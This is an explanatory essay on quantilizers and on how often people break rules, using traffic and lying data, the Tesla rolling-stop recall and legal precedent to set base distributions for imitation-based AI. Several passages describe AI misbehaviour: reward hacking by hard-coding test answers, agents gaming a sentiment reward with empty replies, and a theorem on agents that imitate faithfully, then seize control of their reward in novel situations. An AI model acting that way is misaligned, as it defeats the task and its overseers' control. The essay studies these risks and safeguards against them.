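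The starting rate is a poor guide partly because a correct solution and a successful exploit earned the same reward in these runs. Suppose 20% of answers to an easy problem are correct and 1% are exploits. Keeping only the rewarded answers raises the exploit rate to 4.8%, a lift of 4.8. On a hard problem with 1% of each, the same selection raises the exploit rate to 50%, a lift of 50. Consistent with this, training on easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many of the other orderings did. The researchers suggest that the hard problems then come together late in training, when few correct answers are rewarded alongside the exploits.

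The kind of exploit matters too. In the set with visible examples, many of the answers that passed only those examples were failed attempts at a real solution. Outright hard-coding was much rarer at the start but eventually took over.

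## How often do people skirt rules, and does common practice make it acceptable?

The 30% borderline rate in the courier example was invented. Real rates matter because once a class of acts makes up a fraction q or more of the base distribution, the cap no longer limits how often the quantilizer chooses them.

### Stop signs

Stop signs are a good place to measure rule-skirting because the rule is clear and violations are easy to see. *Compliance with Legal Regulations* (Feest, 1968) reported on drivers at three stop signs in Berkeley, California. Of the 391 who met no cross traffic, 14% stopped fully, 62% rolled through very slowly, 21% slowed only slightly and 4% kept their speed, so about 86% broke the rule as written. In a sample of 72 cars that did meet cross traffic, 78% stopped fully.

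Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study*, a much larger recent count, found a lower rate, with nearly 50% of drivers treating stop signs as yield signs. The cyclists' organization and the traffic-camera company Obvio AI filmed about 49,000 vehicles at 196 intersections, 37 of which had stop signs. Both favor automated enforcement, which Obvio AI provides, and they picked sites where residents had raised safety concerns, so the rate may be higher than on a typical Colorado road. The figure also doesn't separate drivers who met cross traffic from those who didn't, which made the largest difference in Berkeley.

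The rate also depends on what counts as a stop. *Evaluating Driver Braking and Stopping Behavior at Rural Intersections* (2018) classifies stops by a car's lowest speed, counting up to 0.5 mph as a complete stop, up to 5 mph as a rolling stop, and anything faster as no stop. Feest judged by eye and acknowledged that some drivers he counted as rolling may have believed they had stopped.

### Speeding

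According to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 43% of cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads in 2024 when traffic was flowing freely. The figure was 44% on motorways but 9% on single carriageways where the national speed limit applies, which are mostly rural roads.

Most of these breaches are small. In 2022, half of all cars on 30 mph roads were over the limit, but the Department for Transport found that only 5% were over it by more than 10 mph.

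Suppose a designer scores a quantilizer only on speed and uses the 2022 cars on 30 mph roads as its base distribution. The fastest half of those cars were speeding, so the quantilizer always breaks the limit when q is 0.5 or less. Half of the fastest tenth were going over 40 mph, so a 0.1-quantilizer exceeds 40 mph on half its trips, ten times as often as the drivers it samples from. When q is 0.05 or less, it exceeds 40 mph on every trip. No sensible designer would use this score, but any score that rewards early arrival has some of the same effect.

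### Lying for small sums

Economists and psychologists have run hundreds of experiments in which people can gain money by lying. In a typical one, a participant rolls a die in private and receives a dollar for each point reported. The researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can compare the group's reports with what fair dice would produce.

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled 565 experiments on lying, covering 44,050 choices. The researchers estimated that 52% of participants lied in die-roll tasks, based on a shortage of low reports. About 17% of rolls should be a one, so if only 8% of people report a one, about half of those who rolled it must have reported a better roll. People who roll a one have the most to gain by lying, so the researchers treat the 52% estimate as an upper bound. In tasks where people reported how many puzzles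 they had solved, 48% lied. In coin-flip tasks, about 30% of those who tossed the losing side claimed to have won.

Most of these lies were modest. The average die-roll claim was $4.24, compared with $3.50 if everyone had been honest, so people took about 30% of the extra money they could have gained by lying. People given puzzles claimed to have solved only 17% of the ones they had failed to solve. Gerlach and colleagues suggest that people avoid large claims that would look implausible. In 91% of the puzzle experiments, no participant really solved every puzzle, so a perfect score may have been hard to believe.

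Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined data from 90 studies in *Preferences for Truth-telling* and concluded that people lie surprisingly little. This is compatible with about half of people lying, because they measured how much people gained by lying rather than how many lied. Participants gave up about three-quarters of the potential gain. In experiments with a six-sided die, people reported a five more often than chance allows, so some of them lied without reporting a six. Where participants reported many coin flips in a row, fewer than one in 20 claimed to have won every time. Raising the stakes from a few cents to $50 made little difference.

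A base distribution made from these participants would contain many small lies and few large ones. But an agent that sees it has lost the toss can only tell the truth or lie, and lying pays more. About 30% of people in that position lie, so a quantilizer that scores options by money lies every time at any q up to about 0.3.

### The rates beside the cap

The table sets these rates against the highest rate a quantilizer could reach at two values of q.

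| Conduct | Rate among people | Ceiling at q = 10% | Ceiling at q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No full stop, without cross traffic (Berkeley) | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| No slowing at the stop sign (Berkeley) | 4% | 40% | 100% |
| Treating a stop sign as a yield sign (Colorado) | about 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Over the limit on 30 mph roads (Britain, 2022) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| More than 10 mph over on 30 mph roads (Britain, 2022) | 5% | 50% | 100% |
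| More than 10 mph over on single carriageways (Britain, 2022) | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Lying after losing a coin toss | about 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Claiming to win every toss in a series | under 5% | under 50% | up to 100% |

At q = 10%, the cap doesn't limit the common, mild breaches and only loosely limits the flagrant ones. At q = 1%, it limits nothing in the table. The bound on expected hidden cost still holds in every row.

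### Whose behavior, and who was watching

These figures vary, and at stop signs the situation influences them most. In one set of Feest's observations, 15% of drivers stopped fully when there was no cross traffic, compared with 34% of all drivers. If a designer pools the two situations, the base distribution contains 47% rolling stops, but only 21% of drivers who met cross traffic rolled. An agent that samples from the pooled data would therefore roll toward crossing cars more than twice as often as people do. The base distribution has to be specific to the situation the agent is in.

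In Berkeley, 21% of drivers with a passenger made a full stop, compared with 10% of those driving alone. Feest interprets the difference as an effect of social pressure.

Speeding varies by time of day. Business Motoring's *Speeding down since 2018, finds DfT* reports that 70% of cars exceed the limit on 30 mph roads at 5 a.m. The Department for Transport measures speeds where drivers are freest to choose their own, leaving out sites near junctions, hills, sharp bends and speed cameras, and it warns against treating the results as estimates for the whole road network.

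In the lying experiments, 49% of participants lied in laboratories, 41% online or by telephone, and 26% in the field. Part of this gap arises because researchers used different tasks in different places, but the laboratory rate was still about 15 percentage points higher than the field rate after Gerlach and colleagues adjusted for the task and other factors. In die-roll and puzzle experiments, the share of liars was about 36 points lower when researchers could trace individual results. The participants were mostly students in their twenties from rich Western countries, and younger people lied slightly more.

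The pooled rates are therefore poor predictions for any particular setting. Data Colada, a blog that scrutinizes behavioral research, argues that even the coin-flip studies differ too much to combine meaningfully. Gerlach and colleagues themselves found large differences between experiments and signs of publication bias. Small lies are common regardless of the pooled average, but 30% and 52% are unreliable figures for a designer to use in a calculation about expense claims.

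Watching people also changes the data that a designer collects. Drivers who know that a camera is recording them for training will probably stop more often than usual. This would distort most research, but here it may be an advantage. The quantilizer's cap applies to the distribution it samples from, so careful conduct by people who know they are on camera makes a better base than their ordinary conduct. The risk is that a designer will use rates from supervised trials as a guide to data gathered from unsupervised drivers.

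### The rolling-stop recall

Regulators have already had to decide whether a machine may copy a common human breach. In October 2020, Tesla released an update to the test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software that let cars roll through some stop signs. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists seven conditions, all of which had to hold:

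- the owner had switched the function on;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign;
- the car was traveling below 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road entering the intersection had a limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop. These conditions are roughly those in which most of Feest's drivers rolled through, but with tighter limits. The maximum speed was still generous, since 5.6 mph is above the 5 mph cutoff for a rolling stop in the 2018 study of rural intersections.

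Tesla met NHTSA about the "rolling stop" function on January 10 and 19, 2022, and decided on a recall the next day. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect. An over-the-air update would disable the function. Tesla reported no known crashes, injuries or deaths connected with it, but accepted that entering an all-way stop without stopping may increase the risk of collision, which NHTSA (2022) also gave as the consequence of the defect. Tesla's notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, describes the recall as proactive, though the dates suggest that NHTSA's questions prompted it.

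In February 2023, Tesla issued another recall, covering all 362,758 cars with the test software. Fortune (2023) reported that regulators had pressed for it because the software could behave unsafely around intersections and didn't always follow speed limits. One example in the notice was failing to come to a complete stop.

The 2020 function followed conditions that its designers had set, while later versions of the software learned more directly from human driving. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes how staff graded clips from customers' cars so that Tesla could train the system on those where the driver had handled the situation well. Musk, the company's chief executive, told them to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do. Such a driver might well roll through an empty intersection, so this standard would not necessarily remove the conduct that led to the recall.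 Grading clips still changes the base distribution, and a cap computed from all drivers' behavior would not account for that change.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's driver-assistance software had run red lights and driven against traffic. Few people do either on purpose, so these look more like errors than copied habits, and they can't be defended as common practice.

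### The case for custom

According to the argument from custom, a breach that people already tolerate may not be a harm. On this view, if nearly everyone rolls through empty intersections and hardly anyone objects, the written rule is stricter than the one people actually apply to each other. Feest considers this argument and calls the rule that drivers follow in practice the "living law." If that law allows rolling stops, compliance in Berkeley rises from 14% to 76%. The police seemed to accept rolling stops too, since only 617 of the city's 22,158 citations for moving violations in 1966 were for stop signs. Feest still counted rolling stops as violations because he was studying the rule as announced.

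Legislatures sometimes change the written rule to match the practice. Hammon (2024), in *Research*, summarizes an Oregon State University study of laws that let cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs. The researchers found that these laws led neither cyclists nor drivers to act unsafely. Such a law makes a rolling stop legal without changing how dangerous it is. That supports the idea that breaking the rule isn't itself the harm, though a cyclist who misjudges a gap is mostly a danger to themselves, while a driver who does so endangers others.

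Custom may also make strict compliance risky. If the driver behind expects the car in front to roll through a stop sign, a full stop may surprise them.

Bicycle Colorado disputes that rolling stops are harmless. It notes that in 2024 the Colorado State Patrol responded to 401 crashes caused by drivers at intersections, in which 85 people were injured and three died. But those figures include red-light crashes and don't show how many of the drivers had slowed to a crawl first, so they don't measure how much harm a careful rolling stop does.

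### What people do and what they approve of

People may disapprove of an act that many of them commit, such as speeding. Business Motoring's *Summer months see speeding spike as police find drivers doubling limit* cites research by the RAC, a British motoring organization, in which 55% of drivers saw a culture of speeding in the country. In a separate poll, 86% supported measures against excessive speeding, and many of them presumably exceed the limit themselves. The poll doesn't show whether they disapprove of small breaches, however, because they may have taken "excessive" to mean extreme speeding by other people, such as driving at 50 mph past a school.

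The lying experiments give stronger evidence of a gap between what people do and what they find acceptable. Gerlach and colleagues observe that most people who cheat do so only to the extent that they can still appear honest to themselves or others. If participants thought small lies were acceptable, they would have little reason to keep them believable. People also lie less when researchers can trace the lie. So finding that 30% or 50% of participants lied is poor evidence that people accept such lies.

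Whether people break a rule openly is therefore a rough but useful test of whether others accept the practice. People roll through stop signs in front of other drivers, and most police officers let them, whereas people who misreport a die roll hide it. Rolling stops are at least partly tolerated, though the effect of a passenger suggests that some drivers feel a little guilty about them.

### Why tolerance may not extend to one system

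People who object to machines copying human rule-breaking often point to scale. To use invented rates, suppose each of the 53,822 recalled cars rolled through ten stop signs a day, and one roll in ten million injured someone. Together, the cars would cause about one injury every 19 days. A single driver with the same habit would cause one in roughly 2,700 years, on average.

The fleet is only slightly worse than human drivers would be, because people already fail to stop so often. If 53,822 human drivers met the same ten stop signs and failed to stop 86% of the time, they would injure someone about every 22 days. If the harm per act stays the same, scale alone gives no reason to treat the fleet more strictly than the same number of people.

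The better arguments concern what changes when one designer makes the choice for everyone. Human drivers make different mistakes, while a flaw in how the software detects pedestrians would affect every car in the same conditions. Each act may also do more harm as the practice becomes more common, as when many vans use a bus lane. And we tolerate human breaches partly because people are impatient and inattentive, and because enforcement is expensive. Those reasons don't excuse a company that decides in advance that its cars will roll through stop signs, and a regulator can prevent all of those breaches by dealing with that one decision.

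These arguments apply most strongly to acts whose danger depends on perception, such as the rolling stop. They are weaker against an agent that copies a harmless informality, such as starting a letter without the full formal salutation.

### The T.J. Hooper

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American negligence case, raised a similar question about custom. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York met a gale off the New Jersey coast, and each lost a barge. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Other tugs on the same route heard the weather forecasts and took shelter. The tugs' owners could point out that most of the trade had not yet adopted radios.

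Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, held the tugs liable. He accepted that reasonable care is usually the care people commonly take, but held that an entire trade may take less care than is reasonable. Some precautions are so important that even their "universal disregard" doesn't excuse omitting them. A suitable receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and would have kept the barges out of the storm.

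Hand also noted that there was no settled custom in this case, since some tugs carried receivers and others didn't. His remark about universal disregard therefore went further than the facts required, though it is the part lawyers remember. Under this ruling, someone defending an agent can cite common practice as evidence that the agent's conduct was reasonable, but the court still has to compare the cost of the precaution with the harm it would prevent.

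That comparison might come out differently for a machine than for a person. A full stop takes a few seconds, and software doesn't get impatient. On the other hand, the tugs had lost two barges, whereas Tesla knew of no crash from its rolling stops. The case also concerned people who failed to adopt a new safeguard, while a machine that rolls through stop signs skips one that the law already requires.

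### What each view does to the hidden cost

The quantilizer's guarantee takes the hidden cost C as given, so disagreement over whether common practice makes a borderline act acceptable is disagreement over what C to assign that act. A designer who thinks common practice does make it acceptable sets C at or near zero for a careful rolling stop. By that designer's standards, an agent that rolls through every empty intersection does little or no harm, and the high rate of borderline acts in the base distribution doesn't matter.

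A designer who doesn't think common practice makes rule-breaking acceptable can penalize it in two ways. The designer can penalize the breach itself, whatever its consequences, perhaps because a machine that ignores a rule weakens respect for it. Or the designer can penalize only the consequences, but estimate them from how often the whole fleet will break the rule and include the chance that many cars fail together.

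The choice has a large effect on q. Under the earlier formula for uniform scores, the best q is √(2k), where k is the base's average hidden cost. If all the hidden cost comes from the 86% of drivers who fail to stop, and each failure costs 0.01 on a score scale from 0 to 1, then k is 0.0086 and the best q is 0.13. If each failure costs 0.25, the best q is 0.66. If each costs about 0.58 or more, the best q is 1, so the designer should imitate the drivers.

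But an agent that imitates people still fails to stop 86% of the time. If a designer considers that rate unacceptable, no value of q will fix it, because weaker selection only brings the agent back to what people already do.

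## Does a model trained on human conduct keep the human rate of rule-skirting?

The stop-sign counts and lying experiments describe people, but in practice a quantilizer would sample from a model that imitates people, so its base distribution contains the model's errors as well as human habits. For common acts in familiar situations, the model's rate should be close to the human one. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to speed from the data of a driver who sometimes speeds. Acts that people never take are a bigger problem, because training does little to rule them out.

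### What training penalizes

The usual measure of how far one distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same acts,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / Q(a))

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero if P and Q are identical, and it is not symmetric in P and Q. Since P(a) weights each term, KL(P‖Q) is large if an act is common under P but rare under Q, and infinite if an act is possible under P but has zero probability under Q. An act with zero probability under P adds nothing to the sum, whatever its probability under Q.

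Imitation learning usually minimizes KL(people‖model), which is the same as making the recorded human acts as probable as possible under the model (*Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies*, 2026). The reverse divergence, KL(model‖people), would heavily penalize a model for doing what people never do. But computing it requires the probability that people would take each of the model's acts, and a designer has only a record of what people did. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) gives this as the reason for using KL(people‖model).

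Suppose 30% of drivers roll through a certain stop sign, and a model puts the rate at 25%. The divergence is 0.0064 nats. A second model gets the 30% almost exactly right but gives a probability of 0.64% to driving on the pavement, which no driver does, and lowers the probability of everything else in proportion. Its divergence is also 0.0064 nats. Under a 0.1-quantilizer, the first model's error hardly matters, because rolling stops could fill the top tenth at either rate. The second model's error could put the car on the pavement in up to 6.4% of its decisions.

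### From the imitator to the people it imitates

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied how this gap affects a common safeguard. Developers often train a language model to maximize a reward while keeping KL(agent‖imitator) small, where the imitator is an earlier model that only predicts human text. They hope that keeping the agent close to the imitator also keeps it close to human behavior.

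KL(agent‖people) can be infinite even when KL(agent‖imitator) and KL(people‖imitator) are both small. Suppose the only choice is whether to take a certain act. People never take it, the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. Then KL(agent‖imitator) is zero and KL(people‖imitator) is 0.005 nats, but KL(agent‖people) is infinite. Lowering the imitator's probability of taking the act brings KL(people‖imitator) closer to zero, but KL(agent‖people) stays infinite unless that probability is exactly zero.

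The infinity makes this sound worse than it is, since the agent still takes the act only once in 200 decisions. Good imitation does give some protection. If KL(people‖imitator) is ε, the imitator's total probability on acts that people never take is at most 1 − e^(−ε), which is roughly ε when ε is small. A quantilizer can therefore take such acts at most about ε/q of the time, or 1% when ε = 0.001 and q = 0.1.

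This protection is hard to rely on. A developer can't determine ε from the training results, because the model's prediction error also includes the unpredictability of people. And ε is an average over situations like those in the training data, so it gives no limit for new kinds of situations.

### Unprecedented events

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns new situations. Their imitator is an idealized Bayesian model that assigns a starting weight to every computer program that could be generating human behavior, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. It updates the weights on observed human behavior and uses them to average the programs' predictions.

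Now pick an event that has never happened, such as the first time an agent sees a certain kind of road sign. The proof goes as follows:

1. For every program that predicts human behavior, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then switches to pursuing a high score.
2. The twin is longer than the original by some number of bits, Δ. The extra code describes the event, the score, the target to reach and a search for a way to reach it.
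3. Each twin therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original.
4. Human data from before the event can't separate them, since they have made identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
5. Once the event happens, the imitator gives the score-seeking plan at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its probability. An agent can then adopt the plan at a KL cost of at most Δ bits.

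Pursuing the score this way in a new situation uses the same amount of the agent's KL allowance even if people would never do it, because the imitator has no evidence of what they would do there. The agent can also save its allowance by imitating people faithfully until a suitable event occurs.

The theorem matters for safety only if a near-maximal score is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues assume this for capable agents, reasoning that such an agent might get the most reward by taking control of how people reward it. They also concede that the length of the code for the target score is hard to interpret. Specifying the target only to the nearest power of two would keep that code short, but the agent might then get as little as half the best possible score.

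The theorem may also be relevant to ordinary rule-skirting. Whether a person stops at a sign depends on the traffic, the visibility and who is in the car, and a program needs many bits to describe all that. Programs for "never stop" and "always stop" are much shorter. In an unfamiliar setting, an imitator that favors short programs might give both more weight than human data would justify. A score that rewards speed would then favor "never stop". Only 4% of Feest's drivers came close to never stopping when they had no cross traffic.

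### Why more data helps slowly

More human data makes the imitator more accurate in the situations the data covers, but Δ depends on the length of the shortest description of something that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows over time more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm.

The proof uses an event that is always available: reaching a certain step. "The billionth action" and "the trillionth action" are about equally short descriptions, although the second agent has a thousand times as much experience. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

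### The silent teacher

Real language models aren't ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, which was close to the state of the art then but is now well behind it. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent learned to maximize the total score over a 256-token conversation (a token is a word or part of one).

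The agent had a fixed KL allowance of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The researchers had first tried the standard method, a constant penalty per token, but couldn't tune it. A weak penalty had no effect once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one stopped it from learning. They ran three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

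The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, so a long exchange of silences gets a high total reward. The agents used much of their allowance on the first few replies to establish the pattern, after which staying silent used very little of it. With an allowance of 20 nats, they also switched from double to single spacing, which fits more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, they were silent less consistently.

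GPT-3.5, a separate language model, compared the transcripts in pairs and chose the original model's teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. In conversations twice as long with the same total KL limits, empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the KL divergence per token had halved. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the total divergence over a conversation, not the divergence per token.

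An allowance of 10 nats lets an agent always follow a pattern that the imitator produces in about one in 22,000 conversations (e^10 is about 22,000). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats away from human behavior. They didn't measure the human rate, though, and internet text contains many broken transcripts, so silence may be more common in the training data than it seems.

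The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an optimizer pushing an imitator into silence, a simple pattern that people would hardly ever follow. It doesn't show that high-scoring plans are usually simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this score. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version of the work with the same conclusions.

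### What carries over to a quantilizer's cap

Cohen and colleagues prove their results for limits on KL divergence, which restrict an agent less than a quantilizer's cap does. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence from its base of log 10, or 2.3 nats. An agent with the same KL allowance could take an act that the base takes once in a million decisions about 20% of the time if it otherwise stayed close to the base, while the quantilizer could take it at most once in 100,000 decisions. A quantilizer would need a q of about 1 in 22,000 to match the 10-nat allowance in the experiment.

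The cap shares the main weakness because it multiplies the imitator's probabilities, not the human ones. The cost bound becomes 1/q times the imitator's average hidden cost. Suppose the imitator gives a probability of 0.1% to an act that no courier would take, with a hidden cost of 1,000. That adds about 1 to the average hidden cost of 1.55 in the courier example, and about 10 to the bound at q = 0.1.

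The theorem also applies to the cap if the quantilizer chooses a whole plan at once. In the proof, the imitator gives the score-seeking plan a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), so a cap of 2^Δ allows that plan. Since no procedure with the same cap beats a quantilizer's average score, a quantilizer with q = 2^(−Δ) would score at least as high on average as that plan, and the danger is the same. The danger is remote at q = 0.1, where the cap corresponds to only 3.3 bits and the code for a search would probably take hundreds.

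An agent that quantilizes each decision separately gets another 3.3 bits of selection each time, or about 1,000 bits over 300 decisions. The limit on each decision still hinders a sudden switch to a new plan, but not a gradual one.

### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is an imitator that is pessimistic about its own uncertainty. It keeps a set of programs that remain plausible given the data, and gives each act the *lowest* probability that any of them gives it. The leftover probability goes to asking a person what to do. With invented figures for three plausible programs at an unfamiliar junction:

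| Act | Program A | Program B | Program C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop fully | 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Roll through | 30% | 45% | 40% | 30% |
| Drive through at speed | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | | 20% |

If the set includes the program that correctly describes people, the imitator never gives an act more probability than people do. Cohen and colleagues show that with a lenient enough test for plausibility, the probability that the set always includes this program can be as close to 1 as the designer likes. Any limit on KL(agent‖imitator) then also limits KL(agent‖people). The quantilizer's cap is restored too, since 1/q times the imitator's probability is at most 1/q times the human one.

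The remedy changes little for borderline acts because it protects against acts that people might never take. In all three programs, people roll through stop signs at least 30% of the time, so the pessimistic imitator does too.

A person has to be available to answer the agent's questions. Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda proved in earlier work that the probability of asking falls toward zero, in the sense that the sum of its cubes over all time is finite. The sum would be finite even if the probability at step t were t^(−0.4), and the agent would then ask about 6,600 times in its first million decisions. A more lenient plausibility test also admits more programs, and their predictions then differ more often.

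Nobody has tested the remedy on a language model, because computing it exactly is infeasible. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the set of programs, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible. They also acknowledge that staying close to human conduct may limit how far an agent can exceed human performance.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the KL limit with a different safeguard. Its agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers a very large loss possible. After a long run of high rewards, the agent avoids novel schemes because they might lead to that loss, and a trusted human or other mentor takes over whenever its expected reward drops too low. The paper proves that the agent's average performance catches up with that of its best mentor, and that its optimizing part never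 triggers a simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. The second guarantee addresses the weakness behind the 2024 theorem. But if a mentor has ever rolled through a stop sign, that guarantee no longer prevents the agent from doing it.

### Measuring the model's true rate

Designers could replace some of this theory with measurements of how often a model skirts a rule. This is easy for common acts. If a model fails to stop 86% of the time, 100 samples will estimate the rate to within about seven points. Rare acts need far more samples. An act with a probability of 1 in 10,000 could make up 1% of decisions at q = 0.01. To be 95% confident that the act's probability is at most 1 in 10,000, a designer would need about 30,000 samples with no occurrences in each situation.

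Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much small samples can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five language models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. For each request, they took the model's most likely answer and 10,000 randomly sampled ones, and used another model to judge which were harmful.

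| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers as harmful. If it did so for one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to have at least one harmful answer from these errors alone. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests a much smaller error rate, at most about 2 in 100,000 on that model's answers, so most of the increase for the Llama models is probably real.

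Angell and colleagues then used a method called importance sampling to get the same estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activations to make it more willing to give harmful answers, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely it was under the original. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. But they also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a rate measured for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another.

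The method works only if the altered model produces the behavior in the same forms as the original does. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any method can generate realistic examples of rare behavior with little compute. The researchers sampled a billion short responses from a small language model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, and searched them for seven behaviors that a text pattern can detect, such as using a profane word. From these they built 21 tasks, in which the probability of the behavior ranges from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000.

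Writing special prompts or altering activations took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model, while still far from the true distribution. Training a copy of the model on real examples of the behavior eventually did better, but it took about a million runs to match them, and a designer who has collected that many real examples hardly needs the trained copy.

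This doesn't contradict Angell and colleagues, who needed only the total probability of harmful answers and checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples. But that check doesn't work for probabilities below about 1 in 10,000, and estimates from an altered model that misses one form of a behavior will usually be too low. Rule-skirting is harder still to measure, because no text pattern distinguishes a rounded-up expense claim from an honest one.

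### Asking for a good person

A designer might instead ask the model to imitate better people. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests building the base distribution by prompting a language model to describe how a good person would carry out a task, then sampling several answers and keeping the best. Jermyn warns that this prompt also fits people who only think they are good. Asking for someone "good and extremely capable" gets better work but raises the chance of serious harm. Taking the best of very many answers also creates a risk that the model will imitate something other than a person, such as a deceptive AI posing as a capable human.

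Prompting is a kind of selection. RyanCarey (2021) observed in *RyanCarey's Shortform* that a prompted language model resembles a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write that prompt. Conditioning on the prompt can multiply the probability of any text by at most 1/q. If one document in a billion contains such a prompt, the cap is a billion, which is no protection, so the designer needs another reason to trust the prompted distribution.

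Prompting for a "good person" may be the wrong way to avoid rule-skirting, because good people, like Musk's five-star Uber driver, may still roll through an empty junction. The prompt also asks what the person intends to do, and people seldom write down that they plan to double-park. A model trained on text might therefore skirt rules less often in its plans than people do in practice, though it is unclear whether the same would be true of its actions.

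Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to a language model, because any extra power comes with a matching loss of safety and takes a lot of compute. Choosing the best of 1,024 answers takes 1,024 times as much compute as generating one, and gives only 10 bits of selection. A commenter on the post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate people, and expected the statistical trade-off to matter less than whether the training distribution is safe.

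The commenter is right about common breaches, because even a perfect imitator would copy them. But even when the human data is safe, a model trained on it may give some probability to acts that people never take. That statistical error matters a great deal, because a quantilizer can multiply it by up to its cap.

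## Does filtering out rule-skirting acts make the sampled acts safer?

A designer can try to remove rule-skirting acts from the base distribution by running a detector over the recorded acts, deleting the ones it flags, and rescaling the rest so that their frequencies add up to one. This sharply reduces the breaches that the detector recognizes, but it makes the remaining acts slightly more common, including harms that nobody thought to look for.

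### What a filter does to the cap

Let r be the share of the base distribution that survives the filter. Rescaling divides the frequency of each surviving act by r, and a quantilizer then multiplies it by at most 1/q. So for every act,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / (r·q)

Filtering raises the cap on every harm that the filter doesn't look for from 1/q to 1/(rq) times the expected harm under the original base. Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, but a filter shrinks the heap. If it removes 30 bruised but edible apples from a heap of 100 and misses the rotten one, the chance of picking the rotten one rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 70.

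For the borderline acts themselves, let b be their rate in the base, d the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of clean acts that it flags by mistake. Then

r = 1 − b·d − (1 − b)·f

and the borderline rate in the filtered base is b·(1 − d)/r. The acts that the detector missed have grown by the same factor of 1/r as everything else.

Suppose 5% of acts are borderline, and the detector removes 90% of them but also wrongly removes 2% of clean acts. The deleted borderline acts make up 4.5% of the original base and the deleted clean acts 1.9%, so r, the fraction kept, is 93.6%. The remaining borderline acts make up 0.53% of the filtered base.

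| | No filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline rate in the base | 5% | 0.53% |
| Ceiling on that rate after selection, q = 10% | 50% | 5.3% |
| Ceiling on that rate after selection, q = 1% | 100% | 53% |
| Cap on harms the filter ignores, q = 10% | 10 | 10.7 |
| Cap on harms the filter ignores, q = 1% | 100 | 107 |

The filter is well worth using, because it lowers the ceiling on borderline acts by a factor of more than nine and raises the cap on other harms by only 7%. Without it, a designer who wanted a ceiling of 5.3% would need q = 0.94, which is hardly any selection. The filter also helps most with common breaches, because the cap does nothing about a breach that a tenth of people commit.

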